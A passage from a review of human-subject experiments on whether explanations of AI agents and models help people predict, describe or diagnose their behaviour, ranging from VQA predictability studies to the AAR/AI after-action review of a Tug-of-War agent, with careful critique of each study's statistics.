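Hamid and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the strategy-game experiment, found a sharper conflict between describing an agent and predicting what it does. Their 69 participants, who again had no background in AI, watched two agents play a version of noughts and crosses on a board of 36 squares, won by the first to get four in a row. Before each move, the blue agent estimates its chances of winning and losing for each square. It subtracts the chance of losing from the chance of winning to score the square, and uses these scores to choose its move.

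Thirty-four people saw the original displays, three charts of these scores. The other 35 saw a version that a separate team had redesigned to suit people with different ways of solving problems. It showed exact percentages when people pointed at a square, along with a "Top 5 Moves" list of the squares that had scored highest on the agent's previous move. Participants predicted 17 moves across three games. They looked for flaws in the agent's reasoning after each move and answered questions from AAR/AI, the after-action review for AI agents, after each game.

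The researchers scored people's written comments using weights from the agent's creator. The redesign group averaged 129 points and the original group 109 (d = 0.40). People in the redesign group more often said, correctly, that the agent picks squares with high scores and that it doesn't consider its opponent's moves. They also called it random less often. But their predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 0.126, compared with 0.113 in the original group.

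Neither average difference is well established. The difference in descriptions has p = 0.049 on a one-tailed test, which assumes that the redesign could not have made descriptions worse. A two-tailed test, which allows for a change in either direction, would give about 0.098, close to the 0.089 for the difference in predictions. In addition, the scoring counted how often people mentioned an idea, so those who wrote more could score higher without understanding more.

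There is stronger evidence that the redesign's effect on predictions varied from move to move (p = 0.039). The two groups did almost equally well on 11 of the 17 predictions, and the redesign helped on some of the other six and hurt on the rest. It hurt most at move nine of the first game, where 20 of the 34 people with the original displays predicted the agent's square, compared with 8 of the 35 with the redesign. The red agent had just changed the position, and the right square was not on the Top 5 list from the previous move.

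A person can describe an agent better and still predict it worse, because knowing its rule doesn't tell them what the rule will produce next. Suppose the delivery robot's screen lists the five routes that scored highest at the last junction. The trainee sees that the robot took the first one and correctly concludes that it takes the highest-scoring route, but he still doesn't know the scores at the next junction. If he predicts from the old list, he will do well while the streets stay much the same and badly once a lorry blocks the road.

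People with the redesign relied on the old list more often, choosing from it in an average of 3.9 of 14 predictions, compared with 3.5 for the original group. But at move nine, only ten of them based their prediction on the list, compared with five in the original group. Five extra people can't account for a gap of about 12 correct answers, so either something else in the redesign also misled people or the gap was partly luck.

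### Finding the cause of a failure

Explanations look much more useful when people have to say why an agent failed. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make coffee in a simple game world, with odd recipes so that people could not guess the answers from common sense. They deliberately made the agents brittle by always training them in the same surroundings, then moved, blocked or removed an object and recorded what went wrong.

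An agent's world model predicts what will follow from an action by estimating P(next state | current state, action). Singh and colleagues added a reverse world model, which estimates P(current state | next state, action). To produce an explanation, the world model predicts where the action the user wanted would have led, and the reverse model works back from there to a situation in which the agent would have chosen that action. The user sees this situation as a picture, which might show a cow in the place where the agent expected to find one.

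Seventy people watched videos of four failures and saw four snapshots from each. With each snapshot, 37 of the people also saw a picture of what the agent had expected. Everyone then chose one of four objects and one of four phrases to say what had gone wrong, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time.

| What the researchers did | Correct with the expected scene | Correct without it |
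|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four failures | 65% | 27% |

All four differences are large and statistically significant. The people with explanations took no longer than the others (3.6 minutes per failure against 3.7) and rated the work as less demanding. The pictures therefore did not cause the overload that Anderson and colleagues saw, perhaps because they addressed one specific question.

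However, people could answer the test by comparing the two pictures. If the stove is on the left in one and on the right in the other, a person can answer that someone moved the stove without learning how the agent chooses its actions. Singh and colleagues conclude that their explanations improve people's understanding of the agent's policy. Their results show that the pictures help people diagnose a failure they are shown, which is useful, but the researchers did not ask anyone to predict what the agent would do in a different kitchen.

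The people who saw the pictures were also more satisfied and trusted the agent more, but explanations don't always have this effect. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022), two simulated robots played a board game. One explained its moves, while the other only announced them. People found the robot that explained its moves more lively and human-like, but no more competent or intelligent. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* also reports that explaining an autonomous system's actions had no clear benefit, and that in some situations a full explanation did worse than none.

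### Explaining before, during or after the action

Leue and colleagues distinguish explanations given before an action from those given during or after it. The experiments below mostly compare before with after, because a spoken sentence can rarely coincide with a single action.

In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) put 32 people in a simulated self-driving car. Each person experienced four versions of the car: one explained nothing, one explained an action seven seconds beforehand, one explained it within a second afterwards, and one gave its reason and asked for permission. People trusted and preferred the car more when it explained itself beforehand, but their anxiety and workload did not differ. Nobody had to predict or explain the car's actions, so the experiment doesn't show which timing helps people understand the car.

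Du and colleagues wrote that no earlier study had systematically explored the timing of explanations. Researchers had usually compared different kinds of early explanation, or a late explanation with none. For example, in *Why Do I Have to Drive Now?*, Körber, Bengler and Prasch (2017) split 40 people into two equal groups and told only one group why an automated car had asked them to take over, after they had done so. The explanation had no effect on trust or acceptance, but it raised people's own ratings of how well they understood the system. No group got the reason beforehand, so the study can't show whether the delay mattered.

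Much of the advice on when to explain nevertheless comes from this research. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) recommends explaining before the vehicle acts, because earlier studies found that this produced more trust. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) describes studies in which drivers preferred an explanation just before an action, and passengers preferred to get explanations in risky traffic rather than constantly. These findings can help designers avoid annoying or overloading people, but they don't show what people will know about the car a week later.

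Explaining an action in advance can reduce trust. In *Explaining Before or After Acting?*, Stange and Kopp (2021) ran a pre-registered study (one whose plan is recorded beforehand) in which a social robot did something undesirable. People found the behavior less desirable when the robot explained it in advance. Exploratory analyses suggested that they also felt less uncertain about what would happen next, but less in control and less trusting. Perhaps the result differs from Du and colleagues' because a warning about a lane change is more reassuring than a warning about something unwelcome that you can't prevent. Here too, the researchers measured people's perceptions of the robot and its behavior. Feeling less uncertain about the robot's next action is weak evidence of understanding when the robot has just announced that action.

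*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing how the timing of an explanation affects understanding. In this online experiment, 186 people watched three videos of a robot failing to put a screw into a tray called a caddy. In one video, the robot said only that it could not complete its task. In another, after failing, it named the step that had gone wrong, such as detecting the screw. In the third, it noticed a problem in advance and said why it would not be able to continue. People then chose the cause of the failure from a list.

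| Cause of the failure | Correct with no explanation | Correct with an explanation after failing | Correct with an explanation before failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

People also rated the robot with the early explanation as more trustworthy (4.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the late explanation and 3.7 for none). But the early explanation gave the cause of the failure, while the late one gave only the step that failed. The higher scores may therefore be due entirely to the explanation's content rather than its timing. Separating these effects would require another group whose robot fails first and then gives the full cause.

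People's wrong answers closely followed the robot's words. When the bin was empty, 52% of those who heard the late explanation said that the robot could not detect the screws in the bin, compared with 5% of those who heard no explanation. The robot had failed to detect a screw only because there were none, so an accurate description of the failed step led about half of the people who heard it to the wrong cause. Across all the videos, people were also more confident in their answers after the late explanation than after none (5.7 against 5.2 out of 7), even though it barely improved their answers for two of the three failures.

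An early explanation must also leave people enough time to act on it. In *Timing Matters*, 17 people played a game in which a brief cue indicated which color of coin to collect, and they took 2.58 seconds on average to respond. An explanation is harder to follow than the name of a color, so an operator who has to stop a robot would probably need longer. This experiment measured reaction time, so it too does not show whether timing affects understanding.

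### Reading an explanation and learning from it

Direct explanations helped most when people could use them to answer a question about the case being explained. Singh and colleagues' participants had the expected scenes in front of them, and LeMasurier and colleagues' participants had just heard the robot name the cause. Anderson and colleagues asked participants to predict each decision before showing them its explanation, and saw no improvement over 14 decisions. The tasks differed in other ways too, but this is what we would expect if people were mostly reading the answer from the explanation rather than learning how the agent works.

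Studies of this kind usually lack a final test without explanations, and *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) is an example. The researchers simulated 30 robot failures and first asked everyone to diagnose six of them without an explanation, which measured how well people did before getting any help. Later, people diagnosed twelve new failures, with an explanation for each one unless they were in the control group. Everyone saw their score after each answer, so even the control group could learn from feedback. Because the explained group had explanations for all twelve new failures, the results can't show whether they had learned to diagnose failures or still needed the explanations.

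A further stage in which nobody gets an explanation would separate what people learned from the help of having an explanation at hand. Suppose the explained group diagnoses 80% of failures correctly and the control group 45%. If the explained group then falls to 50% without explanations while the control group stays at 45%, only five points of its original 35-point lead came from learning, and the other 30 depended on having the explanation available.

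*Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) partly tested whether people retain what they learn from explanations. People helped a robot through repeated failures while the researchers reduced the explanations from round to round. When the robot failed to place an object, people who had received fuller explanations in earlier rounds were more successful in later rounds, when they were given less explanation. When it failed to carry an object, the explanations made no significant difference. The study was exploratory, and it measured whether people could fix the problem, which they might do by remembering the remedy without understanding the robot. Still, the results suggest that people can retain something from an explanation after it is removed, at least for a few rounds and when it contains something they could not easily work out themselves.

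## Experiments that compare explanations with experience of the agent

People can also learn how an AI system behaves by repeatedly guessing what it will do and then seeing what it does, which is called outcome feedback. An explanation that can't improve on this feedback is of little use to anyone who has time to practise. The experiments below either compare explanations with experience of the system or add explanations to that experience. Several used models that answer questions or sort texts, rather than agents that take a series of actions, so their results are only a rough guide to what people would learn about a robot or a coding agent.

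### Guessing and then seeing the answer

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) ran one of the most direct comparisons in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* They asked 280 online workers to predict how a 2016 model would perform at visual question answering (VQA), which means answering a question about a picture. The model picks its reply from a list of 1,000 answers. In one task, workers said whether the model would answer correctly. In the other, they chose the exact answer they thought it would give.

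Each worker saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 pictures. For the first 50, workers in the feedback groups learned after each guess whether the model had been right, or what it had answered. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

| | Predicting success or failure | Predicting the exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common response overall | 58.29% | 13.4% |
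| Always giving the most common response to that question | – | 31.43% |
| People without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| People with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

For the second task, the researchers paired questions with pictures at random. Earlier research had found that about 79% of such pairs make no sense together. For example, a participant might have to predict what color the model would give for an umbrella in a picture without one. People could still learn to predict the model's answers because they followed patterns. The model often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. It answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" rather than a clock time, and it based its counts of people on the general layout of the scene.

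A worker who learned only the most common answer to their question would improve from 21.27% to 31.43%, about a third of the total gain. The other 20 points required some idea of which pictures led to which answers. For predicting failures, the baseline of 58.29% is an average over seven questions. If the model usually failed on one of them, a worker who saw only that question could beat the average by predicting failure every time. Part of the 13-point gain may come from learning how often the model fails rather than when it fails.

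The researchers also tested three kinds of explanation. The first was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five likeliest answers, with the answers hidden. The second was an attention map, which marks the parts of the picture and the words in the question that the model weighted most. The third, Grad-CAM, also colors the picture, but works backwards from the model's top answer to find the regions that contributed to it.

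None of these explanations made a significant difference when people also had feedback. Nor did they help people who had no feedback and saw an explanation only during the test, or people who saw explanations only during the 50 practice cases.

The bar charts probably contained little information about when the model would fail. Chandrasekaran and colleagues built a simple automatic rule that predicted failure whenever the model's confidence in its top answer was low, and it was right only 60% of the time. The Grad-CAM maps contained more information. A small neural network given the question and the map predicted failures with 73.14% accuracy, compared with 65% for a network given the question and ordinary image features. But the networks learned from a large set of examples, while people had at most 50.

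A person without feedback also has no guide to reading the map. If the map highlights a group of pedestrians in the delivery robot's camera picture, the robot might be about to stop, slow down or turn. The person has to see several maps together with what the robot did next to learn what the highlighting means. Even then, it is easy to find patterns that aren't there, as the researchers noticed when they tried the tasks themselves.

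The test measured only near transfer, because each person saw only one question. Someone who has learned how the model answers "Is it raining?" may know nothing about how it counts people. The 280 workers were divided among two tasks and several versions of each, so the groups were also too small to rule out a modest benefit from the explanations. Finally, people largely learned the crude habits of an old model. They might learn less from 50 guesses about a newer model with fewer habits.

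### Adding explanations to the same examples

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested more strictly whether explanations add anything to examples. They used two classifiers, one that labels film reviews positive or negative and one that predicts from personal records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

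In the forward test, a student studied 16 cases with the correct answers and the model's outputs, then predicted the model's outputs for new cases. The student then studied the same 16 cases again with explanations, and predicted the new cases again. The student could not see the 16 cases during either round of prediction. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right in half of them and wrong in half. A student who was good at judging reviews but knew nothing about the model would therefore score about 50%, which separates skill at the task from understanding of the model.

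In the counterfactual test, students saw a case and the model's output for it, then predicted the output for an altered version of the case. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original output.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation, and two results stood out. LIME, which approximates the model near a given case by adding up a weight for each feature, raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points (p = 0.014). A prototype explanation, which shows the most similar example the model has stored for the class it chose, raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.53 points (p = 0.032). No method clearly helped with film reviews, and neither did a combination of four methods.

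Even the two successes are uncertain. The paper reports 20 such comparisons, counting each method by type of data and again by type of test, so about one would reach p < 0.05 by chance if explanations had no effect. Practice alone might also have raised the scores a little, because everyone saw the explained examples second, after an earlier look at the same examples and a round of practice, and no group had a second look without explanations. But the margins of error were around nine or ten points either way, so the experiment could also have missed real benefits.

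Prototype explanations did better when they were on screen than when students had to remember them. In the forward test, accuracy with them fell by 2.64 points, which could easily be chance. Some students said it was hard to remember what they had learned from the examples. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) addressed this problem by mixing training and testing, so that people had less to remember. The same paper describes work by Treviso and Martins in which people found some explanations useful for predicting a model's output when they had only the explanation. This shows that an explanation can convey the output it accompanies, but not that people can use it to predict other cases.

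One of Hase and Bansal's examples shows why the second step is hard. The model had called a review positive, and a method called Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The explanation implied that similar reviews containing "bittersweet" would probably be positive, but it gave no information about reviews without the word. After people had seen explanations of various kinds, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were right, and no kind of explanation improved accuracy over the first round.

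Two later experiments with VQA models were more favorable to explanations. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020), 90 people predicted whether a model would answer correctly. After each prediction, they saw the correct answer and the model's five most likely answers with their probabilities. Fifteen people saw only this feedback. The other 75 were split into five equal groups and, in alternate blocks of five cases, also saw explanations before predicting. The explanations were attention maps, highlighted objects, or boxes, diagrams and sentences that described the parts of the picture with the most weight. One of the five groups saw every kind.

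The explanations significantly improved people's predictions when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061). Overall accuracy also improved (p = 0.0001). These p-values are probably too small, because the test assumes that more than 10,000 guesses are independent, although only 90 people made them.

Alipour and colleagues held time roughly constant, with sessions of up to an hour. People in the group without explanations had less to read and got through about 275 cases each, while the averages in the other groups ranged from 56 to 122. The people with explanations therefore predicted the model's failures better after far fewer chances to learn from its answers. Holding time constant makes the comparison fairer than giving everyone the same number of cases, because people who aren't reading explanations can spend that time practising.

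Two differences may explain why explanations helped here but not in the 2018 experiment. First, the questions varied from case to case, and the researchers left out yes-or-no and counting questions, so people could not get far by learning that the model usually says "no". Second, some of the explanations were much richer than a heat map and drew on people's written descriptions of the pictures. They could show that the model had given weight to the wrong object, which is a good reason to expect a wrong answer. But the progress the researchers report came in the blocks with explanations, so it may not have lasted without them.

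The explanations could also mislead. When the model was wrong, people who rated an explanation as more helpful made worse predictions. Another group could redraw the attention map and see how the model's answer changed. This group was more confident than the other explanation groups, but its predictions were less accurate on average. The researchers suggest that one round of redrawing per case was too little, and that changing the map showed only how the picture affected the answer, not how the question did.

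In a second study, *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) tested a broader kind of knowledge. People watched a model answer 100 questions in sets of four. After each set, they ranked actions, attributes, objects and numbers by how well the model handled questions about them. Their score was the correlation between their ranking and the true ranking, so 1 would be perfect. Everyone saw the model's answers, and half also saw attention maps.

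| | Correlation by the end without maps | Correlation by the end with maps | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.757 | 0.805 | 0.07 |
| Newer model with object-based maps | 0.611 | 0.921 | 0.00000004 |

The gain with the newer model looks very large, but each of the four groups had only ten people. The p-value is probably so small because the analysis counted many rankings by the same people as separate evidence. Part of the gap also comes from the people without maps, who scored lower with the newer model than the equivalent group did with the older one. The result is still encouraging, because people had to draw a general conclusion about the model and couldn't read it from one map.

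### Instruction, practice and ordinary use

Explanations of how a system works in general have a better record than explanations of single outputs. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, gave 62 people an internet radio service that chose songs and let listeners correct its choices. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on how to use it. About half then had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it judged two artists to be similar, what it measured in a recording, and where it got the words describing each artist's music. All the participants took the service home for five days and were asked to use it for at least two hours.

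Before and after those five days, people answered six questions about situations such as wanting more music like the Beatles. Each question offered four actions, and they had to pick the one that would best steer the service. The researchers weighted the answers by confidence:

S = Σ (correctness × confidence)

where correctness is +1 or −1 and confidence runs from 1 to 4, depending on how many wrong answers the person felt able to rule out. Scores could therefore range from −24 to +24, and a confident mistake cost more than a hesitant one.

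The people who had learned how the service worked scored significantly higher than the other group on both the first day (p = 0.004) and the fifth (p < 0.001). The result was nearly the same when the researchers ignored confidence. Neither group's average changed significantly over the five days, so the instructed group kept what it had learned and the other group learned little or nothing from using the service.

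But the uninstructed group became more confident. On the first day, they rated their certainty about how the service chose songs at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for the instructed group. By the fifth day, their rating had risen to 5.25, and the instructed group's was 5.3. Anyone relying on these self-ratings would have concluded that five days of use had made up for the missing lesson.

The service gave people very little to learn from. Someone who asks for more energetic music and hears a loud song can't tell whether the request caused it, because they don't know what the service would have played otherwise. The comprehension test didn't tell people which of their answers were wrong, either. Kulesza and colleagues contrast their result with research on gesture-recognition systems, where repeated use taught people the main features of how the system worked. Perhaps it is easier to learn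 from a system that responds immediately to each movement.

Experience may also help more after an explanation. Among the instructed people, those who adjusted or inspected the service's choices more often also improved their scores more (r = 0.39, p = 0.031), while the others showed no such relation (r = 0.01). The researchers interpret this to mean that better understanding led people to make more adjustments, but the adjustments may equally have taught something to those who already knew what to look for. With 30 people in one group and 32 in the other, the difference between the correlations is too small to show that the groups really differed.

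*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared instruction with practice more directly. In the study's computer game, a person flies one aircraft and a rule-based agent flies another. Together they must find targets, tell hostile targets from neutral ones, and identify the hostile targets' weapons, which means flying within range of those weapons. The agent's aircraft withstands damage better than the person's.

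Sixty people took part in three groups of 20. One group read a six-page document about the agent's methods, strengths and weaknesses. Another played a practice round with the agent. The third did neither, but all three groups learned how to give the agent commands. Everyone then played four four-minute rounds with the agent, and afterwards took a quiz about what it would do in three situations.

| Quiz question | Document | Practice round | Neither |
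|---|---|---|---|
| Will it choose a distant cluster of targets or a single one nearby? | 60% | 47% | 45% |
| Will it make detours to identify targets on the way to an area it has been sent to? | 80% | 89% | 75% |
| Will it give priority to a quarter of the map with six more targets than the others? | 45% | 47% | 30% |
| Average score out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

The differences in average score are not statistically significant (p = 0.37), and three questions are too few to measure them precisely. If each question had two possible answers, as the first one did, people who guessed would score 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of √(3 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.87. For two groups of 20, the standard error of the difference in average score would be 0.87 × √(2/20), or about 0.27. The document group's 0.35-point lead over the group with neither would therefore have a 95% interval of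 roughly −0.2 to 0.9. The document may have had no effect, or it may have taught people the answer to almost one more of the three questions.

A difference between the groups was harder to find because even the group with neither form of preparation had spent 16 minutes with the agent before the quiz and may have caught up. The third question shows that people can also read a document without learning a fact in it. The agent gives priority to the fullest quarter of the map only if it has at least seven more targets than the next fullest, so a lead of six is not enough. Fewer than half of the people who had read about the agent's decision rules answered correctly, and most participants thought the formulas were too complicated to use during the game.

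Bowers and colleagues found clearer differences in what people did. Both prepared groups sent the agent to identify weapons more often than the unprepared group did, which makes sense because the agent's aircraft was tougher. The gap was largest in the first two rounds, after which the unprepared group began to do the same. The document group used the most direct control. The practice group was more willing to let the agent choose its own priorities, and eight of its members said this worked well, compared with two people in the other groups.

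The groups also talked about the agent differently. Eight people in the document group repeatedly referred to the agent's internal processes, compared with four in the other two groups combined. Fifteen people in the practice group described the agent mainly by its behavior, compared with eight in the document group. Reading thus tended to produce a structural mental model, while practice tended to produce a functional one. Eight readers said they needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read.

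Knowing more about the agent didn't lead to higher scores in the game. The document group averaged 1,287 points, the practice group 1,295 and the others 1,275. Many readers drew a sound conclusion about the agent but stuck to it too rigidly, leaving all the dangerous work to the agent. This protected their own aircraft, but the agent couldn't identify every weapon alone in the time available, so they missed the bonus for finishing early.

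### Watching a fault and hearing it named

A recent experiment with a real robot arm separates watching from being told more clearly, though it didn't test people's understanding directly. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot learns from human demonstrations how to carry a mug across a table. It should keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and people. If the first demonstrations underemphasize one of these aims, the robot can't determine whether the aim is unimportant or the teacher neglected it.

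Twelve people each gave the robot extra demonstrations under three conditions, in varying order. In one, the robot only asked for them. In another, it first carried out a movement based on what it had learned so far, so that people could see the problem. In the third, it named the aim it was uncertain about, such as distance to the laptop. The researchers made sure it always named the right one.

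They then trained the robot on the new demonstrations and measured the change in its normalized reward. Reward rose by 0.021 after the explanation, but fell slightly after people had watched the movement (−0.016) and after a plain request (−0.018). The explanation did significantly better than each of the other conditions (p < 0.001), while watching was no better than a plain request.

However, most of that advantage came from how the robot used the demonstrations. After an explanation, the training program gave extra weight to the aim the robot had named, on the assumption that people had concentrated on it. The other conditions provided no basis for this weighting. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183). Without the extra weighting, even the demonstrations that followed an explanation made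 the robot worse (−0.017). The headline result is therefore mainly evidence that information about what the teacher was focusing on helps to train the robot.

After hearing the explanation, nearly all participants said that in their own demonstrations they concentrated on the aim it named. After watching the robot, they often reported concentrating on the wrong aim. People often couldn't tell from a single faulty movement which of four aims the robot had neglected, even though they knew all four. The experiment doesn't show whether people who heard the explanation would recognize the fault next time.

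Five people preferred the explanation, five the demonstration of the robot's movement and two the plain request. Some of those who preferred the demonstration said it gave them a concrete path to correct. This preference is reasonable if the aim is to correct a particular movement, and it may explain why people value a replay even when they misunderstand why the agent acted as it did.

### Why the results differ

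The studies gave people very different amounts of usable experience, and their explanations covered different things.

| | Experience | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | 50 guesses on one question, each followed by the answer | Clues about one case | Experience helped and explanations added nothing significant |
| Alipour and colleagues, first study | Dozens or hundreds of guesses on varied questions, each followed by the answer | Richer clues about one case | Explanations helped people predict failures |
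| Kulesza and colleagues | Five days of use with no answers to check against | How the system works in general | Explanation helped and use did not |
| Bowers and colleagues | A practice round with no answers to check against | How the agent works in general | Too uncertain to tell |
| Merker and colleagues | One faulty movement | The aim the robot had neglected | Explanation pointed people to the fault |

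Experience helped most when people made a guess and then found out whether it was right, many times in quick succession. Guessing first may help in the same way as retrieval practice. The radio listeners spent much more time with their system but had no such series of guesses and answers, so hours of contact are a poor measure of how much someone has had the chance to learn.

It also matters whether people can learn the fact in question from the system's behavior. After 50 pictures, anyone can see that a model nearly always answers "no rain". But listeners can't learn from any number of songs that the radio service takes its descriptions of artists partly from web pages. The trainee couldn't tell from most recordings of the delivery robot that it counts people either, but he could learn this immediately from a one-sentence explanation.

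Most of the explanations that failed gave clues about single cases and left people to work out what the clues meant. Those that succeeded stated a general rule, named the fault, or gave a strong hint about the case people were judging at that moment. A null result for heat maps is therefore weak evidence against explanations in words. Similarly, if a sentence that names the fault helps people, that is weak evidence that they learn from explanations in general.

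Another reason the results conflict is that the lesson given to the group that did better often resembled the test. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' workers practised on 50 pictures and then did the same task with 50 more. Kulesza and colleagues chose the contents of their extra lesson by going through each way a listener could adjust the service, and then tested people on which adjustment to make. If the radio listeners had spent the extra 15 minutes guessing the next song and then hearing it, they might have become good at predicting songs but remained bad at the quiz. Giving both kinds of test to both groups would show whether one method teaches more or whether each teaches something different.

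People learning from experience in these studies guessed, watched or played, but none of the studies asked them to work out why the system had acted as it did. The results are therefore better evidence about practice with feedback than about deliberate review. Where use alone produced poor results, as with the radio service, a careful review of the same songs might still have worked.

Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured training and free experimentation. The evidence for a combination is mixed, since feedback with heat maps taught people no more than feedback alone. A combination seems most likely to work when the explanation covers something people can't learn from practice, such as how the robot detects a crowd, and people then practise to learn how large a crowd has to be before the robot turns.

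## Experiments on structured review after the agent has acted

Researchers at Oregon State University adapted the US Army's debrief into After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI) and used it to study how people deliberately review an agent's decisions. Some of them had worked on the strategy-game experiment with saliency maps and reward bars. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, a summary of the whole series, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues write that people had been using up their energy on inventing a method for studying the explanations while also trying to understand the agent. AAR/AI gives them such a method.

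### The seven steps

In AAR/AI, one person, the assessor, judges an agent with a facilitator's help. In *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) carried out the steps as follows.

| Step | Who does it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | Facilitator | Explains the setting and how the assessment will work |
| 2. Explain the objective | Facilitator | Says what the agent is trying to achieve |
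| 3. What was supposed to happen? | Facilitator asks, assessor answers | Says what should happen next, before seeing it |
| 4. What happened? | Assessor | Watches the agent act and describes it |
| 5. Why did it happen? | Assessor | Suggests a reason, then reads the agent's explanation and thinks aloud about the reason again |
| 6. What follows from this decision? | Assessor | Says what to change, and whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them |
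| 7. What follows overall? | Assessor | Fills in a questionnaire after the last decision |

Steps 3 to 6 form an inner loop, which the assessor repeats for each decision under review. During the loop, the assessor notes anything good, bad or interesting on an index card, so that nobody has to rely on memory at the end.

In each loop, the assessor commits to a prediction before seeing the action, and to a reason before seeing the explanation. This order matters because it combines effort and help in the way that worked well in research on human learning.

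The question in step 3 is less well designed. Mai and colleagues asked, "What do you think should happen in the next three rounds?" An assessor can answer by predicting what the agent will do, which draws on knowledge of the agent, or by advising what it ought to do, which draws on skill at the game. Of the 122 remarks people made in reply, the researchers classed 71 as about what could happen and 16 as about how to achieve something. The later controlled experiment avoided the problem by asking what the agent would do.

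### How the agent chooses

In all these studies, the agent played Tug-of-War, a game the researchers made with the engine of the strategy game StarCraft II. Two AI players fight along two lanes, and each player has a base at its end of each lane. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's bases. If all four bases survive 40 rounds, the player who owns the base with the lowest health loses.

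In each round, the players receive money and choose what to buy and which lane to put it in. Most purchases are buildings, each of which produces one soldier in every later round. The three types of soldier are marines, banelings and immortals, and each type beats one of the others and loses to the third. The soldiers march and fight automatically.

The agent looks two rounds ahead. It ranks its possible purchases, keeps the best 20, and does the same for the opponent's ten best replies. A neural network called the transition function then predicts the state of the game after each pair of purchases. The agent repeats this from each predicted state, with fewer options, and another network, the evaluation function, estimates its chance of winning from the states at the end. Finally, it works backwards on the assumption that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the agent:

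V(s, a) = min_b W(T(s, a, b))

Here V is the value of purchase a in situation s, b stands for each of the opponent's possible replies, T gives the predicted next state, and W is the value of that state. In an invented example, if a purchase leads to an 80% chance of winning against one reply and 55% against another, its value is the lower figure, 55%. The agent makes the purchase with the highest value.

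The explanation is a diagram of part of this search tree. In the controlled experiment, it showed five of the 20 purchases (the two best, the two worst and one from the middle), along with the states the agent expected afterward and its chance of winning in each line of play. The diagram is more direct evidence about the agent than a heat map, because the agent chooses by searching the tree. But it doesn't show how the networks produce their numbers, and one participant in an earlier study asked, "Where does the % come from?"

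### One decision under review

Khanna and colleagues ran the controlled experiment. Participants watched a replay that paused at the eighth decision point. They predicted which lane the agent would build in and whether it would buy each type of soldier or invest in more income. Then they watched the next round and wrote down what the agent had done. People in the review group also wrote why they thought it had done so and what they would change. Everyone saw the search tree only after writing their answers.

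Lines 1B and 1C in this tree start with the same purchase and differ in what the agent buys a round later. In 1B it buys one marine and estimates a more than 99% chance of winning, by destroying the enemy's top base. In 1C it buys two marines and estimates a 0.1% chance of winning, because it predicts that it will lose its own bottom base. One extra marine can't plausibly turn near-certain victory into near-certain defeat, so the agent's evaluation must be wrong.

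The same predicted state contains a second fault, which comes from the transition function. It shows 21 of the agent's marines in the top lane, although the agent has only four buildings there that produce marines. An assessor who notices both faults clicks on each one and describes it. Assessors in the review group also say why each fault happened and what should change.

A replay alone couldn't reveal either fault, because it shows what the agent bought but not what the agent expected to happen. Khanna and colleagues therefore distinguish a failure (a visibly poor decision) from a fault (the mistaken reasoning that may lead to one). Their experiment tested whether people could find faults.

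The ten faults in the experiment came from the agent's own errors, but the researchers exaggerated nine of them because people in pilot sessions rarely noticed the subtler ones. In line 1C, for example, they changed a predicted win into a predicted loss. People would probably find fewer of an agent's faults if the faults were not exaggerated.

### The first studies

Mai and colleagues tried AAR/AI with 11 students who knew strategy games but had not taken a course in AI. Each student watched a game with 22 decision points and went through the inner loop after every third decision, using paper diagrams of the search tree. Many said the questions kept their thinking organized. Only one found them unhelpful, and that student felt they already understood the agent from experience with such games.

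The researchers also graded the students' remarks on Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank kinds of learning from remembering facts (level 1) to creating new ideas (level 6). Every student reached level 5, evaluation, at least once, and all but one reached level 6. These results don't necessarily show deep understanding, because the scale ranks kinds of remarks regardless of whether they are true. The facilitator had also asked everyone to evaluate the agent and suggest improvements, so remarks at these levels were unsurprising.

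Some of the students' conclusions went too far. One felt certain that the agent was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base, and another thought it had followed a plan for the whole game from the start. The agent looks only two rounds ahead, so the diagrams could not have shown a long-term plan. Even after carefully studying the agent's actual search, the students explained its behavior as they would a human player's.

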